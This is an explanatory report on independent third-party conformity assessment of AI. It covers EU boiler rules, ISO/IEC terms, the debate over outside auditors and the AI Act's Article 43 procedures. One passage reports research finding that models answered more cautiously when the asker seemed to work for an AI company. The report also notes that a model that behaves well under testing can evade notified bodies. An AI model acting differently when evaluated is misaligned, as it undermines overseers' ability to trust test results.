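# Independent Third-Party Conformity Assessment of AI Systems: Outside Auditors and Researchers

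## Conformity assessment and who carries it out

Conformity assessment is the work of showing that a product, service, organisation or person meets requirements set beforehand. Manufacturers do much of this work themselves, but governments often require an outside assessor where a failure could injure or kill people. Outside assessors have become a trade with its own vocabulary, international standards and chain of supervisors. Lawmakers and companies now want outside checks on artificial intelligence (AI) as well, and they have adopted many of the trade's terms, sometimes with different meanings.

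### How a gas boiler reaches the market

A household gas boiler involves every actor in the chain. To be sold in the EU, it must meet the broad "essential requirements" that the EU's legislature set in *Regulation (EU) 2016/426 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). For example, according to the official summary, EUR-Lex's *Appliances burning gaseous fuels*, a boiler in normal use must operate safely and present no danger to people, domestic animals or property. European standards bodies supply the engineering detail in harmonised standards. A manufacturer may use its own solution instead, but if it follows a standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, the authorities presume that the boiler meets the requirements that standard covers.

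The manufacturer compiles a technical file of drawings, calculations, test reports and a risk analysis. It then applies to a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out these assessments. It must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which prevents it from applying to several at once and using the most favourable result. The notified body studies the file and tests specimens. It checks that the manufacturer applied the harmonised standards correctly or, where the manufacturer used an alternative, that the alternative satisfies the essential requirements. If the requirements are met, the notified body issues a certificate valid for at most ten years. Otherwise, it must refuse and give detailed reasons.

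That certificate covers the design. For the boilers it then produces, the manufacturer picks one of four more procedures, including supervised product checks at random intervals and quality assurance of the production process. It signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking only after this step. By signing, the manufacturer takes responsibility for the boiler's compliance, and the notified body's certificate does not relieve it of that responsibility.

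Under the regulation (full text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database), each member state appoints a notifying authority, which assesses organizations that apply to become notified bodies and monitors them after approval. A candidate normally supports its application with a certificate from the national accreditation body, which confirms that assessors are competent and impartial. Accreditation is not compulsory, but it shortens the time other member states and the European Commission have to object to a candidate from two months to two weeks.

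The last actor, the market surveillance authority, deals with boilers already on sale. When it has sufficient reason to believe that a model is dangerous, it investigates and can order the manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall it, even if the boiler complies with every rule. If the authority has to restrict sales itself, it must report whether the fault lay in the boiler or in the harmonised standard, so that the people who can change a bad standard learn of the problem.

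No higher authority accredits the national accreditors, which rely instead on peer evaluation and self-declaration. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), which replaced two older international associations on 1 January 2026, runs an arrangement under which accreditors recognise one another's work on the basis of peer evaluation. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, add that accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with the standard for accreditors.

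Other EU product laws follow the same pattern as the rules for boilers. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, traces this pattern to a 2008 legislative package that supplies model provisions for the EU's product laws. The package is under revision, and a proposal was expected in the third quarter of 2026, according to a European Parliament document (2026). The EU's AI Act also began as product safety law on this model, as Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou (2025) explain in *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act*. In the Act, conformity assessment means demonstrating that a "high-risk" AI system meets requirements ranging from risk management and data quality to human oversight and cybersecurity.

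### The vocabulary

Conformity assessors take their terms from ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that two international standards organisations publish jointly. It distinguishes several ways of collecting evidence. Testing means determining one or more characteristics of an object by following a procedure, such as measuring the carbon monoxide in a boiler's exhaust. Inspection means examining an object and deciding whether it conforms to detailed requirements or, using professional judgement, to general ones. Auditing means obtaining relevant information and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils the requirements.

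According to a note to the ISO/IEC definition of audit, someone must define the requirements before the audit begins. Much of what people call AI auditing consists of probing a model to find out what it will do. That can be excellent work, but if nobody has stated beforehand what the model ought to do, ISO/IEC would not count it as an audit. It is at most testing, and only if the testers follow a procedure.

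A promise comes only with attestation, when someone reviews the evidence from these activities, decides that it is good enough and issues a statement that the object fulfils the requirements. If the object's provider issues the statement, it is a declaration, usually called a supplier's declaration of conformity. If an independent body issues it, it is certification. Accreditation is also an independent statement, but it is about an assessment body. The boiler needs both a certificate from the notified body and a declaration from the manufacturer. For many other goods a declaration is enough. Carnahan and Phelps write that regulators generally rely on one when nonconformity would do little harm, when penalties deter false declarations, or when the authorities can remove bad products from the market.

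A statement of conformity can also lapse. The assessor keeps it valid through surveillance, which means repeating parts of the assessment, and can suspend or withdraw it if the object no longer conforms.

The terms first, second and third party describe who performs a conformity assessment. The first party provides the object being assessed or is itself that object, as when a company audits its own factory. The second party has a user's interest in the object, as a buyer does. The third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object. The labels depend on the particular assessment and object, so the same firm can be a third party in one assessment and a first party in another.

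The definitions differ from ordinary usage in two ways. First, an outside consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its control still performs a first-party activity, so a developer does not obtain a third-party assessment simply by paying another firm. Second, ISO/IEC include regulators and consumer organisations among their examples of second parties, because they represent users' interests. By that reasoning, a government institute that tests AI models to protect the public is arguably a second party. Writers on AI almost always call it a third party, meaning only that it is neither the developer nor a customer, and this looser usage is now too common to correct.

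The vocabulary also distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control or authority, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An independent assessor may still lack impartiality, for example if it hopes that a big client passes.

### Products, management systems and people

Certificates that look alike can cover very different things. A product certificate confirms that a product, such as a particular model of boiler, meets specified requirements. A management-system certificate covers how an organisation runs part of its business, such as quality control or information security. Auditors compare the organisation's written policies with the relevant standard, then check on a continuing basis whether staff follow them. A certificate for a person confirms that they have the skills for a job, such as managing food safety in a factory.

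Anyone reading an AI company's certificate has to know what was assessed. A developer can hold a valid certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for AI, and still release a model that gives dangerous advice. The certificate is evidence that the company has procedures and follows them, but it is at best indirect evidence about any particular model.

Even a product certificate covers only what its standard covers. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot tested against a standard for the electrical safety of its cord. However careful the laboratory is, those tests do not examine the heating element.

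Each kind of assessor must meet its own standard, which accreditors use to decide whether an assessor is fit for the work.

| Assessor | What its work covers | Standard for the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | Characteristics of the samples it tests | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Inspection body | Designs, products, processes or installations it examines | ISO/IEC 17020 |
| Product certifier | A product, process or service | ISO/IEC 17065 |
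| Management-system certifier | How an organisation runs part of its business | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
| Certifier of persons | An individual's competence | ISO/IEC 17024 |
| Accreditation body | The competence and impartiality of assessors | ISO/IEC 17011 |

One organisation may have to meet several of these standards. The US workplace safety regulator, for example, requires the private laboratories that approve workplace equipment to comply with ISO/IEC 17025 and ISO/IEC 17065, because they both test and certify products.

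### Four kinds of outsider who assess AI

The closest AI equivalent of the boiler's assessor is an officially designated body, which gets its authority from the state. Notified bodies have this role for some high-risk systems under the AI Act, and independent verification organisations have a comparable one in some US laws and bills. In the European model, the developer is the client and normally pays the fee, and the law tries to limit the harm this can do. The boiler regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, forbids a notified body to tie its managers' and assessors' pay to the number of assessments they carry out or to the results, or to take on consultancy that conflicts with its independence. Where the law requires the body's certificate, a manufacturer cannot lawfully sell the product without one, and an assessor that later finds a fault can suspend or withdraw it.

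An auditor that a developer voluntarily hires and pays has only the authority its contract gives it, plus any reputation or accreditation it already has. Its report may persuade a customer to buy or an insurer to offer cover, but a bad report does not by itself keep a system off the market. Audit criteria are another difficulty. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by a US Commerce Department agency, warned that without consensus standards an AI audit may turn into a weighing of many factors, which makes it critical to disclose the audit's scope and methods. One organisation that advised the agency wanted audits to stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions, because auditors might be liable for false assurance. The two positions are hard to reconcile at present because a yes-or-no question needs an agreed standard.

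Developers also invite evaluators to test particular models, often before release. The evaluator may be a government institute or a private research group, and its only authority is the developer's permission. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Some of these evaluators may therefore resemble ISO/IEC's controlled consultant more than the word "independent" suggests. Government institutes use public money, while some private evaluators charge fees and others rely on grants.

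An invited evaluation leads to changes mostly by persuading the developer to make them. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, found safety problems in models before release, and according to Brundage and colleagues the developers then dealt with them. This is evidence that such testing improves products, but it comes from cases in which the developer agreed to the test and chose to act on the results. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that test AI models or certify products, so they are partly arguing for their own line of work.

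Academics, journalists and campaign groups also assess AI systems uninvited, using ordinary accounts on public products. Nobody grants them authority, and the developer's terms of use may forbid the research. A university, a newspaper or a foundation pays for the work. They usually publish their findings, which can embarrass a developer into fixing a problem or give a regulator grounds to investigate. Traditional product law already allows for outside evidence of this kind. A market surveillance authority may act on any sufficient reason to believe that a boiler is dangerous, and the European Commission must investigate when somebody brings it doubts about a notified body's competence. Most outside assessments of AI rely on public products and public information. Brundage and colleagues judge them valuable but insufficient, since public material rarely reveals the exact conditions of a developer's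 own tests or whether the developer held back bad results.

### Why AI fits awkwardly

The boiler procedure works because a few specimens can represent thousands of boilers. A language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, and a small change of wording can matter, so tests yield failure rates with a margin of error. If an assessor runs $n$ independent trials and sees no failures, the highest failure rate $p$ compatible with that result at 95% confidence solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives roughly $p = 3/n$. A thousand clean trials are therefore still compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures a day in a service that answers a million requests a day. Even this bound holds only if the test questions resemble those that users will ask, and for a general-purpose model nobody knows what those will be. A boiler's assessor has a legal definition of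 normal use that specifies even the fluctuation in gas pressure, whereas developers and their customers use the same AI model in medicine, software and schools.

Models also change after release. A boiler's certificate can last ten years because the design stays the same, and *Regulation (EU) 2016/426 of the European Parliament and of the Council* obliges the manufacturer to seek additional approval for any modification that may affect conformity. AI developers adjust their models and the surrounding software all the time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". They want audit findings to carry explicit conditions and to expire automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Certification already uses surveillance, suspension and withdrawal for objects that change, so the idea is not entirely new.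 The main difficulties are keeping up with the pace of change and deciding which of a developer's many small changes should reopen the assessment.

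## Whether an outside assessor should be used

Every developer tests its AI systems to some extent, so the practical question is who else should assess them. A developer can rely on its own assessment, commission an outside firm, submit the system to a public authority, or combine these. In the United States, the largest developers have moved towards supporting outside assessment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in 2024 for working out a testing regime gradually. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a state bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June 2026 for mandatory third-party tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*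 (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI backs a federal bill to place outside evaluators inside frontier developers. Trade associations have been more reluctant to support outside assessment.

### The case for outsiders

A developer that evaluates its own model benefits from a favorable result. Soder and Oueslati (2025) argue in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a statement for the European think tank interface, that this conflict of interest matters especially for general-purpose AI because testers have so much discretion over method. To find out whether a model will help with a cyberattack, for instance, a tester must decide which tasks to set, which tools to supply, how many attempts to allow and when to stop. A tester who stops early makes the model appear safer without falsifying any results.

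Their historical examples are weaker than their reasoning. They cite Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as evidence against relying on internal checks, but Enron and Wirecard both paid outside auditors who approved false accounts for years. Those two cases show that companies hide bad news and that hiring an outsider does not necessarily reveal it.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives a better example. American Airlines supplied a booking program that put its own flights at the top of the results, even when they were longer or more expensive. An audit uncovered the practice, which the airline's president defended before Congress as "the competitive raison d'etre for having created the system". Internal testers would have found that the program worked as the airline intended.

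Outsiders also find harms that a developer never thought to look for. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, rated Black people as riskier than white people even after controlling for prior crimes, age, gender and actual reoffending. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic image-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, and Twitter later confirmed it.

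Expertise is a less contentious reason to use an outside assessor. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, says that outsiders can check whether a safety conclusion holds under a different method of testing, and can supply specialist skills or extra staff during busy periods. Soder and Oueslati add that a thorough evaluation may need anyone from cybersecurity experts to social scientists. Large companies can employ such people, but small ones mostly have to bring them in from outside.

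Public trust also matters, to business customers as well as citizens. A car manufacturer can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a small firm that builds a product on a large developer's model usually has to accept the developer's terms or go without the model. It also has no practical way to check the model in depth. Soder and Oueslati expect independent assessments to speed up the adoption of AI in Europe by giving such firms reliable information. That is plausible, but they offer no data from other industries to support it.

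### The precedent in European product law

Soder and Oueslati question why general-purpose AI models should be exempt from outside assessment when syringes and boilers need it. They also point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to undergo an independent audit every year, even though the platforms hold sensitive information and few firms had experience of such audits.

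*Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos and colleagues, Weizenbaum Institute, 2025) finds a similar inconsistency within the AI Act. Where AI is part of a product covered by older safety laws, those laws regularly require an outside assessor. For most other high-risk systems, the provider does the assessment. An AI component in a medical device will therefore usually need an outside assessment, while a program that ranks job applicants usually will not. Berendt and colleagues think this gets the priorities wrong, since systems used in education, employment, migration and policing can violate people's fundamental rights.

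The precedent is real, but Soder and Oueslati overstate it when they write that the EU requires external assessment in all safety-critical industries. As Berendt and colleagues acknowledge, even the older product laws sometimes allow an internal assessment if the product meets certain technical requirements. More importantly, assessors of language models mostly lack the kind of agreed tests that engineers have for boilers. The precedent is therefore good evidence that the EU distrusts self-assessment of dangerous products, but much weaker evidence that an outsider would know what to measure. Two of the Weizenbaum paper's nine authors also work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a certification company that could gain business from mandatory audits.

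### The objections

The industry has stated its objections most fully in California. The version of SB 813 that the Assembly committee considered in July 2026 would create a commission to write standards for AI auditors, but it did not require any company to hire one. TechNet, a technology trade association, still opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless it was amended. Both groups had also joined other associations in a letter against AB 1405, a companion bill on auditors. The governor signed both bills in September, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026).

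**Trade secrets and security.** In their letter, the associations ask for auditors who have a duty to protect trade secrets and other proprietary information. With AI, the danger goes beyond commercial loss, because someone who stole a model's parameters could run it without the developer's safeguards. Each additional person with access adds some risk, so bringing in any outsider raises this concern. The best reply is that the risk justifies limiting what outsiders see and under what conditions, but seldom justifies excluding them. Anthropic's own proposal, which the committee quotes, would forbid evaluators to copy, keep or disclose confidential information but otherwise leave them largely free to publish, including criticism of the developer.

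Somebody still has to decide what counts as confidential. Under a plan that Amodei published in September 2026, Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material from its evaluators' reports, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) quotes Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, as saying that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". If she is right, the developer should not make the final decision about them.

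**There are too few competent assessors.** The same letter calls the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". The associations had an interest in saying so, but NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024) also found that the supply of capable evaluators lagged behind the technology. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, sets a particularly high bar. He told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team.

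Soder and Oueslati reply that a requirement would bring new assessors into the market. They would make outside assessment the default for general-purpose models and exempt a developer only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. But a developer that wants an exemption has an incentive to search badly, so a public authority would have to confirm that the search had failed. The shortage of assessors is a good reason to start with a few dangerous systems and expand later, while still using competent outsiders where they exist.

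The Chamber points out that established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years, whereas SB 813 would ask seven commissioners to cover standards for everything from healthcare to transport. TechNet fears that, with Ohio and Connecticut pursuing their own schemes, companies will face several incompatible sets of "best practices". Both are fair criticisms of this particular design, and the committee partly addressed them. It suggested that working groups draft the standards, and its amendments directed the commission to align with existing frameworks and accept reports that companies had prepared for similar requirements elsewhere.

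The alternative also has problems. A standard that takes many years to write may be obsolete by the time it is published, and Berendt and colleagues complain that large, well-funded companies dominate the European standards committees. In any case, a developer that assesses itself needs a standard just as much as an outside assessor does.

Soder and Oueslati call the cost of an assessment minimal for the handful of companies that spend millions or billions on training a model. That seems right for frontier developers, but the cost is a heavier burden for a start-up selling one high-risk system. The EU relies on self-assessment partly to spare providers an administrative burden. Uniform requirements can also help big companies by keeping out rivals that cannot afford to comply. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports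 that the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil-liberties organisation, has warned of such "regulatory moats". Legislators can reduce the problem by matching the assessment to the risk and subsidising small firms. Some delay is unavoidable whenever an outsider must finish before release, so delay is an objection to outside assessment itself.

A bad outside assessment can do more damage than a bad self-assessment because people are more likely to believe it. Independence rules may not prevent this. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) found that the employment check in the rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of AI testers, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.

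Tests can also mislead. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying who seemed to be asking. According to Krywko, the differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the person asking appeared to work for an AI company. This is a reason to distrust any certificate that relies on a model's good behaviour during tests, and a modest argument for using outsiders, who can approach a model as ordinary users do.

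The most sensible response is to make narrower promises. Under the committee's amendments to SB 813, a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive. An assessor can also report failure rates and the limits of its tests without declaring the system safe.

### What outside assessment needs in order to work

Many of these objections are about how a scheme works once it exists. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Bogen et al., 2026) warns that a badly built scheme could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

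A companion piece, CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), counts eight factors that assessment requires to be effective. Bogen gave Rubio-Licht a shorter list of what must accompany outside testing:

- standards for measurement
- channels for telling the relevant people outside the company when a system fails a safety check
- an obligation to fix the deficiencies
- a clear allocation of responsibilities, so that the evaluation does not become a box-ticking exercise

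The EU's boiler rules have a version of each of the four, from harmonised standards to the manufacturer's signed declaration. An AI developer that only invites an evaluator in has promised none of them. The obligation to fix deficiencies probably matters most, because without it even an excellent assessor depends on the developer's goodwill to get problems fixed.

CDT's warning about neglected harms also applies to the developers' own plans. Broadband Breakfast, drawing on CDT's work, reports that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. An assessor a company hires to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons is unlikely to discover that the model gives worse advice to some groups of users.

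### Are commissioned auditors enough?

*Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers and civil society need a guaranteed place in AI auditing. Unlike ISO/IEC, it classes any auditor under contract to the developer as a second party and reserves "third party" for people with no such contract, including academics, journalists, campaign groups and regulators.

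Hartmann and colleagues want the law to give researchers, journalists and civil-society groups access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems. They have two main reasons. First, researchers and civil society try to prevent or uncover harm even when no requirement covers it, while a conformity assessment checks only for compliance. Second, a contracted auditor may cater to its client, which creates a risk of "audit washing". The Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers access to data from large platforms, but the AI Act has no equivalent.

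The first reason is strong. Nobody had commissioned the people who exposed problems in COMPAS and Twitter's cropping tool, and an auditor with a fixed checklist might have passed both. But we cannot tell from these cases how much uninvited research catches, because only the successful investigations make the news. Twitter's users also had an easy task, since anyone could see how the tool cropped a photograph.

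The conclusion that this gives researchers a right of access needs more support. A contract could require a commissioned auditor to look for harms that no standard mentions, and a regulator could do the same with legal powers that academics lack. Hartmann and colleagues exclude the regulator's role from their paper, so they do not show that researchers would do better than a well-funded authority.

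Even so, their material contains a good reason to want both. The Rotterdam government's system for detecting welfare fraud frequently labelled immigrants as fraudsters. The paper notes that public inspectors are not genuinely independent when they audit the state's systems. Researchers who choose their own questions can investigate what neither companies nor governments want to know.

Outside researchers cannot replace the other assessors. They usually work after release and with little access, they have no obligation to examine any particular system, and some face legal threats. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, an exposé published after its release would come too late. Hartmann and colleagues' argument supports adding researchers to commissioned or public assessment. The Weizenbaum paper's call for participation is not independent confirmation, because Hartmann and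 Berendt co-wrote both papers.

### Choosing an assessor

The case for a public authority is strongest where an assessor must handle state secrets or be able to stop a release. Soder and Oueslati want governments to expand their own evaluation teams alongside the private market. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* favors licensed private verifiers over a bigger government tester, arguing that adequate tests do not exist yet and that a licensed industry would attract the money and talent to develop them. That is a good argument for funding the science of measurement, but it does not show that private firms would use the money better than a public institute. Licensing firms to verify safety before anyone can measure it also risks the false reassurance that critics fear.

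A rough calculation helps with the more ordinary choice between self-assessment and an outsider. An outsider is worth using when

$$q \times g \times H > C$$

where $q$ is the probability that the system has a serious fault, $H$ is the harm the fault would do, $g$ is how much the outsider raises the chance that somebody finds and fixes it in time, and $C$ is the cost of the assessment, including delay and the risk of leaks. With a 2% chance of a fault that would do $100 million of harm, and an outsider who raises the chance of a timely fix by 25 percentage points, an assessment is worth up to $500,000. Nobody can supply reliable figures for a frontier model, but the formula shows where to look. In particular, $g$ is small if users would spot the fault quickly, if the developer would look for it just as hard, or if no available test can detect it. It can even be negative, if a certificate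 leads the developer or its customers to relax their own checks.

| Feature of the system | Self-assessment may be enough | Reason for an outsider | Who is best placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | Failures are minor and reversible | Failures could injure people or cost them a job or benefit | A commissioned body whose refusal blocks the sale; a public authority for catastrophic risks |
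| Visibility of failures | Users notice quickly and can complain or switch | Failures show up only across many cases, or too late | Researchers with access to data; before release, a commissioned body or public authority |
| Developer's incentives | The developer bears most of the cost of failure | The developer profits from the fault, or others bear the cost | An assessor whom the developer neither chooses nor controls |
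| Maturity of the tests | The developer can apply an agreed test and publish the results | The test is agreed but easy to manipulate, or no agreed test exists | A commissioned certifier if the test is agreed; otherwise a public authority or researchers, who report findings without certifying |

The rows can lead to different answers, and severity should usually count most. A spelling checker needs no outside assessor, since its mistakes are easy to see and do little harm. A program that ranks job applicants needs a commissioned audit against fixed criteria, because a rejected applicant sees only one decision and not the pattern across thousands. Researchers should also have enough access to look for problems that the criteria miss. For a frontier model that might help with biological weapons, a public authority should lead the tests before release, hire private specialists where it lacks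 the skills, and publish as much of its findings as security allows.

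## The European procedure for AI systems and models

Article 43 of the EU's AI Act largely determines who assesses a high-risk AI system. For most kinds of system, the provider (the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name) does the assessment. Only a few kinds need an outside assessor, called a notified body. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate rules that don't involve notified bodies.

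Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and changed parts of the scheme just before it was due to take effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's version of the Act, marks the changes. The requirements for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The postponement does not cover Article 43, so its procedures are already law, but until those dates there are no binding requirements to assess a system against.

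### Finding the right procedure

A provider must first determine whether its system is high-risk. Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. A provider can claim an exemption if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but never if the system profiles people.

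AI is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, for which EU safety law requires an outside assessment. Under the Omnibus, AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

For every area in Annex III except biometrics, Article 43 prescribes internal control, a procedure described in Annex VI that requires no outside review before the system is sold. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after release match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking and, in most cases, registers the system in an EU database.

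The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to these other areas without new legislation. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. An early extension is therefore unlikely while assessors are scarce, even if internal control works badly.

Biometric systems are the exception. Their provider may choose between internal control and a notified body only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are late or inadequate. The provider must use a notified body if no such standards or specifications exist, if it has applied a standard only in part, or if it has not applied the available specifications. If the EU has cited a standard with a restriction, the provider must use a notified body for the restricted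 part.

This rule comes from ordinary product law, where an outsider has little left to judge if the manufacturer follows an agreed standard. That makes sense for a gas valve, because the standard sets limits that anyone can measure. For face recognition, the rule can work only as well as the relevant standards, and most of them do not exist yet.

AI inside a regulated product follows the procedure that the product's own safety law prescribes, with the AI Act's requirements added to it.

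| System | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone system in any area except biometrics | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system that fully follows harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Any other high-risk biometric system | A notified body, or a public authority if police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use it | 2 December 2027 |
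| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever the product's safety law prescribes, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

### A hiring tool and a face-recognition system

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. Recruitment falls under the employment area of Annex III, and because the software profiles people, the company cannot claim the exemption for low-risk uses. The company does its own assessment, under the internal control procedure, whether or not it follows any standard. It may also hire an auditor, but the auditor's opinion has no status in the procedure and cannot block the sale. If the company tests too little for bias, the first outsider with the power to act is a market surveillance authority, which would probably act only after employers have used the software to reject people.

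The company may avoid internal control for a while. Under the transitional rules, a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 has to comply only once its design changes significantly. According to the Omnibus's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs of an EU law), this also applies to later units of the same type and model if one unit was lawfully on the market before that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. These rules benefit companies that launch early and then leave the design alone, although few AI companies can do that for long.

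A face-recognition system is harder to classify because its category depends on its use. Software that compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph only verifies that people are who they claim to be, which Annex III excludes. Software that picks banned fans out of a stadium crowd identifies people at a distance and without their active involvement, so it counts as remote biometric identification, which is high-risk where the law permits it.

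The stadium system's provider must next check whether it has fully applied harmonised standards for the Act's requirements on high-risk systems. In late 2026 it cannot have done so, because those standards are still being developed. If they are still unfinished in December 2027, the provider will have to go to a notified body of its choice. It could assess the system itself if the standards are ready by then and it applies them in full.

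A provider that supplies the police and uses the notified-body procedure cannot choose its assessor. The market surveillance authority for law enforcement, which may be the national data protection authority, acts as the notified body. As Article 43 stands, a provider that fully applies the standards can choose internal control instead, like any other provider. If there is an urgent threat to life, the police may start using a system before the assessment is finished and request authorisation afterwards. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results.

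### What a notified body does

The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives the full notified-body procedure. The provider first applies to a notified body with the documentation of its quality management system, a list of the AI systems covered by it, and the technical documentation for each one. It declares in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another body. It then lodges another application for the particular system it wants to sell. Smaller companies may use a simplified documentation form, which the notified body must accept.

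The body first reviews the provider's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its AI and for managing data. It sends the provider its conclusions and a decision with reasons. This review resembles an ordinary management-system audit and has the same weakness.

The body then assesses the system itself, mainly by examining the technical documentation. Where relevant, the provider must give the body full access to the training, validation and testing datasets, but only as far as its task requires. This access can be remote, subject to security safeguards.

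If the documentation leaves doubts, the notified body can demand more evidence or tell the provider to run further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the body, it must carry out adequate tests itself. An AI system could therefore obtain a certificate without the notified body ever running it, if the documentation and the provider's own test results were convincing. This is an important difference from the boiler procedure, in which the notified body routinely tests specimens.

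The body can get access to the trained model and its parameters only as a last resort. It must need the access to assess conformity, must have exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient, and must submit a reasoned request. Laws on trade secrets and intellectual property continue to apply. These conditions protect the provider's valuable property, but they make it harder to find faults that outside tests are likely to miss. If a model behaves well whenever someone tests it, the body will have little evidence to justify a request for access.

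If the system meets the requirements, the body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", which identifies the system and states any conditions on the certificate's validity. Otherwise, it must refuse and give detailed reasons. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider has to retrain it before reapplying, which for a large system could cost far more than the assessment. The body reports refusals to its national authority and to the other notified bodies, so a rejected provider will find it hard to switch to a more lenient one.

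Article 44 also requires an appeal procedure against the notified body's decisions, including the certificates it issues, but does not specify who hears appeals or who may bring them. Providers can be expected to appeal against refusals. Someone harmed by a certified system would have more reason than its provider to challenge the certificate, but the article does not expressly give them that right.

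After issuing the certificate, the body visits the provider's premises, carries out periodic audits, and reviews changes that could affect compliance. It may also run additional tests. This work leaves much to the individual assessor's judgement. A draft European standard, prEN 18285, is meant to make assessments more consistent. According to VDE, a German electrotechnical association, the draft sets out the phases of an assessment and the types of evidence needed for each requirement.

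The Omnibus created a variant procedure for systems directly supervised by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act at EU level. These are mainly systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that belong to very large online platforms or search engines. When such a system needs an outside assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which must assign the work to a notified body. The provider still pays the body directly, but the Commission can withdraw the assignment immediately if the body's work is inadequate.

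In practice, the variant will mostly apply to biometric systems, such as an emotion-recognition product that a large developer builds on its own model. It is still better than the ordinary arrangement, because an assessor that wants more work has to satisfy the Commission as well as the provider.

### AI inside medical devices and other products

Software that looks for tumours in X-rays normally already needs assessment by a notified body under the EU's medical-device law. The AI Act adds its own requirements, on matters such as data quality and human oversight, to that assessment rather than creating a separate procedure. The rules in Annex VII on access to datasets and models, the body's own tests and retraining also apply.

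The Omnibus was meant to simplify the rules, but it expanded this assessment somewhat by adding the provider's quality management system for AI and the later surveillance of that system. The lawmakers call this a technical correction. A manufacturer may include the AI procedures in its existing quality management system, so the extra work may be modest for an established medical-device company. If a product also falls under one of the uses in Annex III, the product procedure takes precedence.

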